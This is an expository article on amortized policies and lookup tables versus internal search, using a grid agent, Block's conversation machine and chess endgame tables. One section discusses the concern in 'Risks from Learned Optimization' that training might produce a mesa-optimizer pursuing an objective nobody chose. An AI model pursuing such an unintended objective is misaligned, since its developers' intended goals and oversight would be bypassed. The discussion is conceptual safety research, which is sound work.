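# Amortized policies and lookup tables that reach goals without internal search

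## Search, stored responses and two definitions of an optimizer

A system can reliably reach a goal in two ways. It can compare possible actions when it has to act and take the one that scores best, or it can carry out a response produced earlier by a process such as design, training or evolution. Chess endgame tables, precomputed controllers and animal habits are common examples of the second way. The two can look the same from outside. Researchers in machine learning, control, psychology and philosophy have each described this distinction in their own terms, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether to call a system of the second kind an "optimizer" or only the product of one.

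### An agent on a five-by-five grid

An agent is on one cell of a five-by-five grid. It can move north, south, east or west, one cell at a time, and its task is to reach the north-east corner.

One version of the agent runs a breadth-first search before every move. The program starts from the agent's current cell and lists the cells one move away, then the cells two moves away, and so on, recording the neighbour from which it reached each cell. When it reaches the corner, it traces the path back to the start, makes the first move of that path, and discards the rest before searching again on the next step.

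The other version holds a table with 24 entries, one for each cell except the corner. Each entry is a single word, such as "east". The program looks up the entry for the current cell and makes that move.

The cell farthest from the target is the opposite corner, four columns and four rows away, so a shortest path never takes more than 8 moves. Breadth-first search always finds a shortest path, because it reaches nearer cells before farther ones. If the designer filled in the table by running the search once from each cell and copying down the first move, the table sends the agent along exactly the same paths. Pushing either agent to another cell in mid-journey only gives it a new starting point, from which it again needs at most 8 moves. There are 24 cells to start from, and on each of them the two versions make the same move, so no test of their moves on this grid can tell them apart. (A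 stopwatch might, or a look at the code, but those are tests of something else.)

Some of the cells can also hold walls. The corner and the agent's cell stay open, and each of the other 23 cells may be open or walled. That makes 2²³, or 8,388,608, patterns of walls for each of the agent's 24 possible positions, so a table that covers every case needs 24 × 2²³, or 201,326,592, entries. (In some cases the walls block every route to the corner, and the entry has to read "no path".) The search program stays the same length, provided that it reads a map and skips any cell marked as a wall.

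A phone could still hold a table of that size, which takes about 75 megabytes at three bits an entry. But the table grows quickly with the grid, and by the same count a six-by-six grid needs 35 × 2³⁴ entries, about 601 billion. The search program uses more computation per move, since it may have to visit two dozen cells where the table needs one retrieval.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation a system can observe. On the open grid, the two programs implement the same policy by different means. A lookup table is a policy stored as explicit entries, one response for each input, with no computation beyond finding the entry. The input can be a whole history of observations. Pollett (2022), in notes for a university course on AI, describes a "table-driven agent" that adds each new percept to a running list and looks up the whole list, so the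 table needs an entry for every history. With 24 possible readings, there are 24⁵, or 7,962,624, possible histories of five steps. Pollett says the key challenge of AI is to get rational behaviour "from a smallish program rather than a vast table".

A simple rule can also reach the goal without searching or storing an entry for each cell. On the open grid, the two-line rule "go east until the edge, then go north" arrives from every cell within 8 moves, but one badly placed wall is enough to make it fail.

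Internal search means generating several candidate actions or plans while acting, scoring them against an objective and choosing by the score. In breadth-first search, the candidates are paths and the score is a path's length. The program generates shorter paths first, so the first path to reach the corner is a shortest one and the program can stop there. The objective is the quantity that a designer, a training process or the system itself uses to score outcomes. Here it is the number of moves to the corner, with fewer being better. The designer used the same objective to fill in the table, but it appears nowhere in the table's 24 entries.

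A world model is information inside a system about what each action leads to in each situation. The search program has one, because it needs information such as the fact that moving east from the third column leads to the fourth in order to extend a path. The table stores moves such as "east" but no information about where they lead.

The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, on which a training process fitted a policy or for which somebody filled in a table. For the small table, it is the 24 cells of the open grid, each counted once. A situation is off distribution if it never or almost never appears in the training distribution. A grid with a wall is off distribution for the small table, and an agent that follows the entry "east" into the wall will keep trying to move east.

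### Direct and amortized optimization

Filling in the table takes work. Somebody has to find the right move for each cell before the agent sets out, and after that each move costs next to nothing. An amortized policy is a policy of this kind, whose costly problem-solving took place in advance, usually in training, so that acting needs only a fixed, cheap computation. To amortize a cost is to spread it out: the more often the agent consults the table, the less of the original effort falls on each use. (A table filled in at random is a lookup table too, but it amortizes nothing.)

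Most amortized policies in use are neural networks. Someone who could not store 201 million entries might solve a few million walled grids and train a network to output the first move from the map and the agent's position. The network would perform the same sequence of arithmetic operations for every map. Unlike a table with missing entries, it would also give an answer for maps outside its training data, though that answer might be wrong.

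Beren Millidge contrasted amortized optimization with search in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimization computes a response when a new situation arises. The essay's standard example is a planner that builds a tree of possible moves to choose one, and can search as deep as time and computing power allow. Amortized optimization takes a set of inputs with their successful solutions and fits a function that maps inputs to solutions. It then solves a new problem by evaluating that function.

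Write x for the input, y for a candidate answer and f(y; x) for the score of that answer, lower being better. Direct optimization is then

y⋆(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

where "argmin over y" means the y that makes the expression smallest. This minimization runs afresh for every x. Amortized optimization is

φ⋆ = argmin over φ of E[ L( y⋆(x), g(x; φ) ) ]

Here g is a function with adjustable parameters φ, such as the weights of a neural network. L measures how far g's answer is from the solved answer y⋆(x), and E takes the average over the set of solved inputs. This minimization runs once and yields the parameters φ⋆. The answer to any later input x is g(x; φ⋆), which requires no further minimization. Millidge writes both formulas for a problem in Bayesian statistics, where y stands for the parameters of a probability distribution and f for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures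 how much two distributions differ. On the grid, x is the agent's position together with the map, y is the next move, and f(y; x) is the number of moves that a journey beginning with y will take.

The idea is older than the essay. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), the term arose among statisticians who needed fast approximations to Bayesian inference, while people in reinforcement learning (training by reward) had been doing much the same without the name. Amos defines an amortized method by six components: an objective, the set of possible answers, the set of inputs, a probability distribution over those inputs (the training distribution), the model, and the loss that training reduces. The training distribution is part of the definition because the model has to do well on average over it, so inputs with negligible probability hardly affect the fit.

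Amortization does not require solved examples. Amos describes a second kind of loss, which puts the model's own answer into the objective and lowers the average result directly. Reinforcement learning generally lacks solutions too, and Millidge describes the substitutes, including estimates of future reward that the system corrects step by step. The formula above, which uses the solution y⋆(x), is therefore only the simplest case of amortization.

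In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

The tutorial also distinguishes fully amortized models from semi-amortized ones, which is close to the difference between the two grid agents. A fully amortized model maps the input to a solution without access to the objective, while a semi-amortized model uses the objective, typically to improve an initial guess over several steps. *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, an online guide to decision-making methods, makes a similar distinction. Only one of its four classes of policy maps the state to a decision without solving an optimization problem, and that class includes both lookup tables and neural networks.

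Semi-amortized systems combine stored answers with search in varying proportions. Millidge's example is the Go program AlphaGo, which is at its core a search that relies on amortized predictions. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026) quantified the tradeoff between memory and computation in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*. Their system stores M solved problems, retrieves the solution to the nearest one, and improves it with K steps of gradient descent, each of which shifts the answer in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. They asked how large M must be for the answer to come within ε of the best possible on every problem in the family.

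For smooth, strongly convex objectives (roughly, bowls that curve upward in every direction), the required M is at most of the order of (ρᴷ/ε)ᵈ and at least of the order of (ρᴷ/√ε)ᵈ. Here d is the number of parameters that tell one problem in the family from another, and ρ is a number below 1 that reflects how fast gradient descent converges. With K = 0 the system only retrieves, and the memory it needs grows exponentially with d, much as the big table doubles with every additional cell that may be walled. Each step of computation at run time cuts both bounds by a factor of 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is one half and d is 10, that factor is 1,024. For certain flatter objectives, Pan and colleagues found a threshold in K past which more memory brings no benefit. Their theorems cover convex problems, where going downhill always leads to the best answer, so they don't apply to a maze. The trade-off between memory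 and run-time computation probably holds for a wider range of problems than the theorems cover.

### The definition by search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defined "optimizer" to address the worry that training might produce a system that itself optimizes for an objective nobody chose. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Such a system is an optimizer in the search sense.

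Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the optimizer is the person who searched through possible stoppers and found one that worked. They distinguish a system's purpose, which comes from whatever process selected it, from a goal that the system pursues by its own search. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but it may not have a goal.

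Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's weights. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer and the criterion it applies the base objective. If training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, that system is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ because programmers specify only the base objective. A lookup table has no mesa-objective, since, as the paper remarks in passing, a model that learns the right output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer.

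They also define a behavioural objective, the one that a perfect method of inferring objectives from behaviour would recover. The two grid agents have the same behavioural objective, but this tells us little about them, because arguably every object has one. Even a brick has the objective of doing whatever a brick does. *Defining optimization* includes the same problem among its difficult cases, since one can name the exact outcome of any course of events as the target and declare it perfectly achieved.

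So whoever applies the search definition has to look inside the system. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives the example of a black box that appears to calculate some function. Any finite record of its inputs and outputs is consistent with a stored table. An observer could even test all 201,326,592 cases on the walled grid without ruling out a table, because a complete one would pass them all.

Inspecting a system's internals may not show whether it is an optimizer either. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that a given model would be hard to classify both for this reason and because people could learn so little from a neural network's weights. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, though they assume it is sufficient and say that this assumption needs more work.

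Why would training ever produce search, when it could produce stored responses? Their answer begins with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities. Suppose that an environment comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to apply, and it takes f(x) of them to build a system that can apply x bits of its own at run time. Training spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits over all N variants, whereas the system can direct its own x bits entirely at the variant in front of it. Each variant therefore receives

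(P − f(x)) / N + x

and as N grows, the second term dominates. The open grid has N = 1. The walled grid has millions of patterns, though many of them share the same good moves, and the model assumes that no two variants do. The authors themselves say that several of its assumptions are questionable.

Their second argument is about program length. For example, a list of every turn through one long maze is long, while a general maze-solving program is fairly short. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce search even if it used only one maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, since it favours working out the route beforehand and storing it.

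### The definition by outcome

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) starts from physical systems instead of algorithms. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve into a small set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that still tends toward the same targets when something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not include search, an objective or representation.

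Flint's first illustration is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next step begins to correct it, and the program still converges on the same number. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer. The program also uses an explicit objective to improve its estimate, so it fits both definitions. A ball in a valley fits only Flint's. It runs no algorithm, but it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and does so again if someone moves it, so the valley and ball together are a weak optimizing system. Moving billiard balls and satellites are not optimizing systems, because after a nudge the balls come to rest somewhere else and a satellite stays in its new orbit.

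The bottle cap also fails this definition, but for a different reason. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

Many readers will object to calling the ball an optimizer. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions let in simple attractors of this kind, while people care about optimization because it is in some way unusual or impressive. Flint accepts the ball as an optimizer and treats optimization as a matter of degree. For example, a system with a robot that carries the ball over any barrier in its way withstands many more kinds of disturbance than a ball moved by gravity alone.

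Robustness is one of three measures in the essay. Another, duality, is how clearly the part that does the optimizing can be distinguished from the part it acts on, which is easy for a robot and a vase but not for a growing tree. The third, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it an optimizing system. The grid agents do differ on this measure. Changing the stored location of the target sends the search program to the south-west corner, but redirecting the table requires rewriting every entry from "east" or "north" to "west" or "south".

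Strictly, Flint's term applies only to whole systems. Flint compares asking which component is the optimizer to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A person needs a liver to earn money, but that doesn't mean the liver is optimizing for money. Similarly, the grid, the agent and its program together may form an optimizing system, but the table alone cannot. A looser usage applies the same test to the agent. In this outcome sense, an optimizer is a system that brings its surroundings to a small set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbances.

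Under the looser definition, as under the original, whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on which starting points and disturbances one considers, because every basin has an edge and no system withstands every disturbance. With 24 entries and an open grid, the table-driven agent meets the condition if the only possible disturbance is a push to another cell, but not if someone may also put up a wall.

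## Block's conversation machine

The table for the open grid has 24 entries. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a far larger one, which would hold a reply to everything a person could type in an hour. He used it to argue that a system can behave just as an intelligent being would without having any intelligence. Block was writing about thought, not optimization, but his case resembles that of the two grid agents, which make the same moves by different processes.

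### The definition under attack

Block argues against the view that behaviour settles whether something is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than others. The best-known version of this view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

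Before attacking the view, Block repairs its weaker points. A definition that relies on human judges makes intelligence depend on how gullible or prejudiced the judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judges and supposes that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without circularity, which he considers an enormous concession. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, since someone who is paralysed or playing dumb has it without using it.

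Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is then the capacity to reply sensibly to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The usual objections to behaviourism do not refute this definition. One of them is that a perfect actor can feign pain without feeling any, so pain cannot consist in behaviour alone. But it is hard to see how anyone could feign intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

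Block's own position, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. This allows for intelligent beings that process information differently from humans. If friendly Martians turned out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, Block would think it chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His position requires only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out.

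### How the machine replies

Suppose that an interrogator and the machine take turns and type one sentence each. Block calls a string of sentences typable if a human typist could type it in an hour or less. There are finitely many typable strings, because there are finitely many things one can type in an hour. A typable string is sensible if every second sentence, the machine's share, is a reasonable thing to say at that point. (If the interrogator asks for nonsense, a nonsensical answer is sensible.)

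A large and clever team, with a very large grant, writes down all the sensible strings and records them on tape. To keep the replies in character, the team might give the answers that one particular person would give, and Block proposes his Aunt Bertha. The machine then works like this:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings on the tape that begin with A, picks one of them at random, and types its second sentence, B.
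3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is over.

Block calls this a "string-searching" machine, but it only searches for a recorded entry. It performs no internal search, because it has no objective and does not score possible replies against each other. If anyone compared replies, the team did so earlier, when deciding what to record.

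In a second version, the team arranges the conversations as a tree. It writes one sensible reply to each possible opening, then one to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on down every branch. This saves much tape, because conversations that begin the same way share their beginning. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) describes another saving in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Each point in the tree has a single fixed reply, so the interrogator's remarks determine the rest of the conversation, and the machine can look up those remarks alone.

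McDermott also saw that the table has to store timing as well as words. Aunt Bertha will probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a machine that answered both at the same speed would arouse suspicion. Each reply therefore needs a list of times saying when to print each character. Because the table includes Aunt Bertha's pauses, a stopwatch would not expose the machine, though it might tell the two grid agents apart.

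If the programmers have done their job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types, so it is intelligent by the definition. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else thought of. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear each question before answering it, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. The machine, unlike the radio, therefore has the capacity that the definition requires.

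Block thinks the same method would work for behaviour in general. A being whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list all the sequences, with a movement for each, and so build a robot that acts as a person would in every situation by looking up each movement.

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already imagined a machine that stores an arbitrarily chosen reply to everything anyone could say to it. They wrote that, with the right dictionary of replies, it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not match the ordinary idea of thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber quotes the passage in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007).

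### Programmers, grandmasters and the word "intelligent"

Block attributes the conversation machine's intelligence to its programmers, but he does not think the same is true of every machine that people design. He argues that a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems has its own intelligence, just as a child does, whatever the parents did to produce it. When the conversation machine makes a clever pun, however, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun for that conversation. The grid agents differ in the same way. Someone who fills in a table has to find all the routes first, which the author of a breadth-first search does not need to do.

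Another objection is that Block is merely changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about internal processing, when people normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs. Block replies with a chess story that he had heard was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's answer on the first board, and continues this way throughout. An onlooker might think Jones a genius, but would change their mind on learning his method. Block concludes that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, and that a performance misleads to the extent that it echoes somebody else's intelligence.

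Block qualifies this in a footnote. A table that came about by cosmic accident would not echo anyone's intelligence, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent. In his view, the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. He admits that he can't say much more about it. He compares himself to someone who has no good definition of life but can still reject one that counts paper clips as alive.

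The argument therefore depends on the reader agreeing that the table is clearly unintelligent. McDermott says that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees, but he suspects that they are judging the trivial program that does the lookup, when they should be comparing a person with the whole table.

### Size and length

An imagined objector in Block's paper calculates the size of the table. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of these make sense and an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

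The tree version needs far fewer entries because it has to branch only where the interrogator speaks. If the interrogator supplies 50 of the 100 sentences, the same assumptions give 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. But these assumptions leave out the gibberish an interrogator might type. In online comments, NedBlock (2010), an account in Block's name, insists that the programmers must provide a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces. McDermott allows the interrogator up to 500 characters a turn, made up mostly of common words in any order, and counts about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. He estimates that the tree for fifty exchanges has about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, though multiplying his figures gives more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

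Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition is supposed to state what intelligence is, so one conceivable system that meets it without being intelligent would refute it. He says that the definition could instead be treated as a law of psychology, but that a machine too big to be physically possible might still break no law of psychology.

He also tries to show that the machine might be physically possible, but these arguments are weaker. One is that the test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) calculated in *GAZP vs. GLUT* that even then, covering all conversations of twenty ten-word remarks would take 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. ("GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table".) Another argument is that programmers could combine a smaller tree with "a bag of tricks". In McDermott's example, the judge says "My name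 is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, but a program that can store the name in a variable needs only one. Such a program has started to compute its replies, and McDermott argues that anyone who shrinks the table substantially this way is doing research in artificial intelligence. In the 2010 comments, "NedBlock" concedes that the machine is impossible and repeats that the point is conceptual.

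The table also has a maximum length, so one could object that a judge can expose the machine by talking for long enough. Block points out that people have a limit too, since few could pass a test lasting ninety years and none could pass one lasting five hundred. The objector may answer that people could in principle go on forever if nothing interfered, whereas a table would still run out. Block accepts this, but replies that to say what counts as interference, one has to distinguish a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motives, and a behaviourist may not appeal to such things. The programmers could also keep adding to the tape while the machine is talking, without ever seeing the questions.

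The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the objection most relevant to search. He argued that acting intelligently is difficult in practice because it requires avoiding exponential growth, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such growth, which would exclude the table. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new definition includes a condition on how the system works inside. He adds that the condition is hard to state correctly. If the system must avoid exponential growth altogether, humans may fail, since perhaps their brains only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is sufficient, some version of the table may pass.

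Block also calls the condition ad hoc and suggests a machine that might get round it. The machine would calculate the path of every elementary particle in someone's body to work out what that person would type. Its workload need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet Block doubts that it would be thinking. He admits that he has not argued this properly. Shieber doesn't find the condition ad hoc, because a ban on exponential storage is a precise way of saying that the system must not have memorized its answers.

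### Can a test of behaviour exclude the table?

Block inferred from his example that one has to consider a system's internal processes to judge whether it is intelligent. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour. On this view the example supports a version of behaviourism, and the processes inside an intelligent being could be chaotic without this mattering to psychology. Block stipulated that every reply within the hour is sensible, so anyone who takes this view has to find the fault in other behaviour, such as what the machine would do in the sixty-first minute. A critic who thinks an hour of sensible conversation is all that intelligence requires cannot identify any such fault.

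Shieber grants that the table is logically possible, but argues that a short conversation can show that the replies do not come from any table small enough to physically exist.

Shieber's argument starts from the fact that a judge can't try every possible conversation but can pick some at random. If a machine would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, and the judge holds k conversations chosen at random, the probability that the machine does well in more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber compares this to an interactive proof in computer science, where someone becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions and can make the chance of error as small as they like.

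Storage limits how long a conversation the table can cover. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of things a judge might plausibly have typed, and a table that covers any fixed share of them must double too. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, by assuming one bit in every smallest physically meaningful volume and then rounding up by sixteen orders of magnitude. A table reaches that size after about 670 doublings, so it would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would run out after about 800 words.

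Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, reworked the figures and allowed for the time that signals take to travel:

| Assumption about the table | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| It fills the universe, and signals take no time | 36.6 seconds |
| Signals travel no faster than light | about 27 seconds |
| Surface area also limits the information in a region, as work on quantum gravity implies | about 18 seconds |
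| It has a radius of one mile and stores a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The speed of light matters because a larger table holds more replies, but fetching them takes longer. Shieber's blog post *…“blockhead” argument…* summarizes the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the one-mile machine better than the other machines.

The calculation's limit is based on surface area, so it holds even if matter is infinitely divisible, as Block suggested it might be. The calculation does assume unpredictable judges, because a table of answers to common questions will do much better against a judge who asks those questions. The test excludes only machines that memorize their replies. A machine of modest size that computes its replies will pass or fail according to how well it converses, and Shieber says that some other argument might still show the Turing test to be insufficient.

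Block and Shieber can therefore both be right. Sensible replies do not logically guarantee intelligence, but in this universe a minute of sensible replies to well-chosen questions is overwhelming evidence that the machine isn't just looking up complete conversations. Similarly, some table would fit any finite record of behaviour, but memory limits can still show that an agent isn't using a complete one. An agent with only a megabyte of memory that handles random patterns of walls on the five-by-five grid cannot be using the complete table, which takes about 75 megabytes. It might still be using a simple rule that works on most maps.

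### Where the table comes from

In Block's story, people create the table by imagining every conversation. McDermott argues that a team large enough to act out all the conversations would have an unimaginable number of mental states, and that the table would be a recording of them. He therefore rules this method out and proposes another.

Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind and converses as well as a person. Programmers routinely speed up programs by calculating some results in advance, and software can do this automatically. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that often multiplies numbers between 1 and 100 could store all 10,000 products and look them up instead of multiplying. Doing the same with the model of the mind until every possible conversation is stored would produce Block's table, without anyone having to think up the replies.

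McDermott argues that one should grant the table whatever mental states one would grant the original program, because it has the same intelligence and just a shorter lifespan. His official conclusion is only that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. His argument counts against Block's remark that the intelligence is the programmers', since no programmer thought of the puns. But it doesn't refute Block's footnote about the cosmic accident, which says that what matters is how elementary the machine's processing is. By that standard, calculating everything in advance removes the intelligence along with the intermediate steps. The two disagree over whether thinking consists partly in those steps or only in a structure that the table preserves, and neither has an argument that should persuade the other.

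Yudkowsky is concerned with consciousness rather than intelligence. He imagines replacing a human brain with a giant table that makes the body talk about its inner life and write philosophy papers about it. Almost any other table of that size would produce noise, so there must be an explanation for why this one produces talk about consciousness. He calls the search for that explanation "Follow-The-Improbability".

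If someone calculated the table from a description of a human brain, then the brain explains why the table talks about consciousness. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which can also talk about consciousness without being conscious, because there is a person at the other end. If a factory instead makes every possible table and something picks out the one that talks like a human, the explanation lies in whatever picked it, which is probably conscious. He says much the same about a chatbot that recombines what people have written about consciousness, since the people who wrote the original texts were conscious.

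The philosopher can insist that someone drew the right table by pure chance. Yudkowsky replies that the improbability then comes from the philosopher, who is conscious and has specified the result. Yudkowsky thinks a table that was actually drawn this way would not be conscious, though he says this is only his opinion. Block likewise says that a table made by accident would not be intelligent.

The grid is small enough to calculate how unlikely a correct table is to arise by chance. Suppose each of the 24 entries is chosen at random from the four directions. In the top row only "east" is right, and in the right-hand column only "north" is, so each of these eight entries has a one in four chance of being right. In the other 16 cells either of those two moves lies on a shortest path, so each entry has a one in two chance. The chance that the whole table is right is (1/4)⁸ × (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in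 2³², which is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Anyone who finds a correct table should therefore suspect that some process selected it, and on the grid that process was a breadth-first search.

The same reasoning applies to agents. A giant table can apparently behave like an agent without having a world model, a goal or any search. But it may not be a direct counterexample to the idea that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure, because perhaps only a process with those features could have produced the table or picked it out from all the others. The structure would then have existed earlier, in that process. How well this defends the idea depends on which processes count as agent-like. If natural selection counts, almost any well-adapted behaviour has a suitable origin, which makes the idea much easier to defend but much less informative.

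### From "intelligent" to "optimizer"

Block shows that two systems can behave identically and still differ in a way that matters for how to classify them. The same is true of optimizers in the search sense. The conversation machine is not an optimizer because it never compares replies, while a program that considered many replies and chose the best would be one, even if it said exactly the same things. This classification doesn't depend on an intuition about toasters, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes a condition about internal processes. McDermott's argument doesn't change it either, because although it may be unclear whether a system would still have a mind after being turned into a table, it would clearly no longer search internally.

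Block's case against definitions based on behaviour doesn't apply to the outcome sense of "optimizer". His argument works because people already have an idea of thinking, and the table seems to them not to think. The outcome sense concerns only whether a system reliably reaches its targets, so a simple internal mechanism is no objection to it. Jones's copying, for example, is no evidence that he understands chess, but it guarantees him one point out of two. The two games are identical and he plays opposite sides in them, so he either wins one and loses the other or draws both.

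Suppose that Block's team had written every reply to get the interrogator to type the word "yes" by the end of the hour. If the replies achieved this for most openings and most ways of changing the subject, the machine would be an optimizer in the outcome sense, with the interrogator's remarks as the disturbances. It would steer the interrogator just as effectively without understanding or comparing anything.

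How the table was made doesn't affect whether it meets either definition. A grid table that somebody filled in correctly by luck takes the agent to the corner as reliably as one copied from a search, and neither table searches. But knowing the table's origin helps an observer find the objective. The people who wrote the conversation machine's replies could explain what counts as a sensible reply, but the machine itself contains no description of it.

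Block could set aside the size of the table and the one-hour limit because a claim about a concept has to hold in every conceivable case. Both limits matter here, because whether something is an optimizer in the outcome sense always depends on a range of starting points and disturbances. The machine that steers people towards "yes" stops doing so when the hour is up, and a version that someone could build would fail much sooner, at the first remark missing from its table.

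## Solved games stored as tables

People have built complete tables for chess endgames and for one form of poker, though nobody can build Block's conversation machine. The largest tables have hundreds of trillions of entries, far fewer than Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The chess tables are correct for all the positions and rules they cover. The poker table is so close to perfect play that a lifetime of games would not reliably reveal the difference.

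### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase is a set of files containing an entry for every position with at most a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Each entry gives the outcome if both sides play perfectly, and usually also a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, traces the idea to early proposals by Richard Bellman and Ken Thompson.

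The method, retrograde analysis, starts at the end of the game. For king and queen against king, with White holding the queen, it goes like this:

1. The program lists every way of placing the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, so the Black king needs only ten squares. That leaves at most 10 × 60 × 62, or 37,200, arrangements.
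2. It marks every position in which Black is to move and is in checkmate.
3. It goes back one White move. If White has at least one move that leads to a marked position, White wins, and the program marks this position too.
4. It goes back one Black move. If every legal Black move leads to a marked position, Black loses. A single escape is enough to leave the position unmarked.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, recording the round in which it marks each position, until a round adds nothing. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

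Suppose the Black king is on c8, the White king on c6 and the queen on h7, with Black to move. The Black king can only move to b8, where the queen mates on b7, or to d8, where it mates on d7. Both moves lead to positions marked in the first round, so the program marks this one as lost for Black. If the White king is on d5 instead and it is White's turn, moving it to c6 reaches that position, so White wins in two moves. The last new wins in this ending appear in the tenth round, because White never needs more than ten moves.

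Black can sometimes capture the queen, which leaves two bare kings and a draw. In larger endings, captures and promotions lead into other tables, so those tables have to exist first. *Op1*, an article by the free chess site Lichess on its newest tables, gives the order for solving eight-piece endings. The seven-piece tables cover every position that a capture leads to. The program can then solve the endings without pawns, then those with one pawn (which may turn into a queen, rook, bishop or knight), then those with two, and so on up to six.

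### Reading a move from the table

Most tablebases store values, not moves. To choose a move, a program lists the legal moves, looks up the position that each one leads to, and plays the move with the best result. The distances matter as well as the outcomes, because with outcomes alone a program could move from one won position to another without ever getting closer to mate.

Strictly speaking, this is internal search, but the search is only one move deep and the scores come from a file. The program also has a small world model, since it needs the rules of movement to list the next positions.

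Making this comparison once for every position and storing the chosen move gives a pure lookup table. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes an endgame strategy in this form and a backward procedure for checking that the stored moves always win. The two formats lead to the same play if they break ties the same way. The grid table could likewise store each cell's distance from the corner instead of "east" or "north".

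### Seven pieces and part of eight

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of seven-piece chess tables in 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the work took five months on two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory. The tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 distinct legal positions and take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

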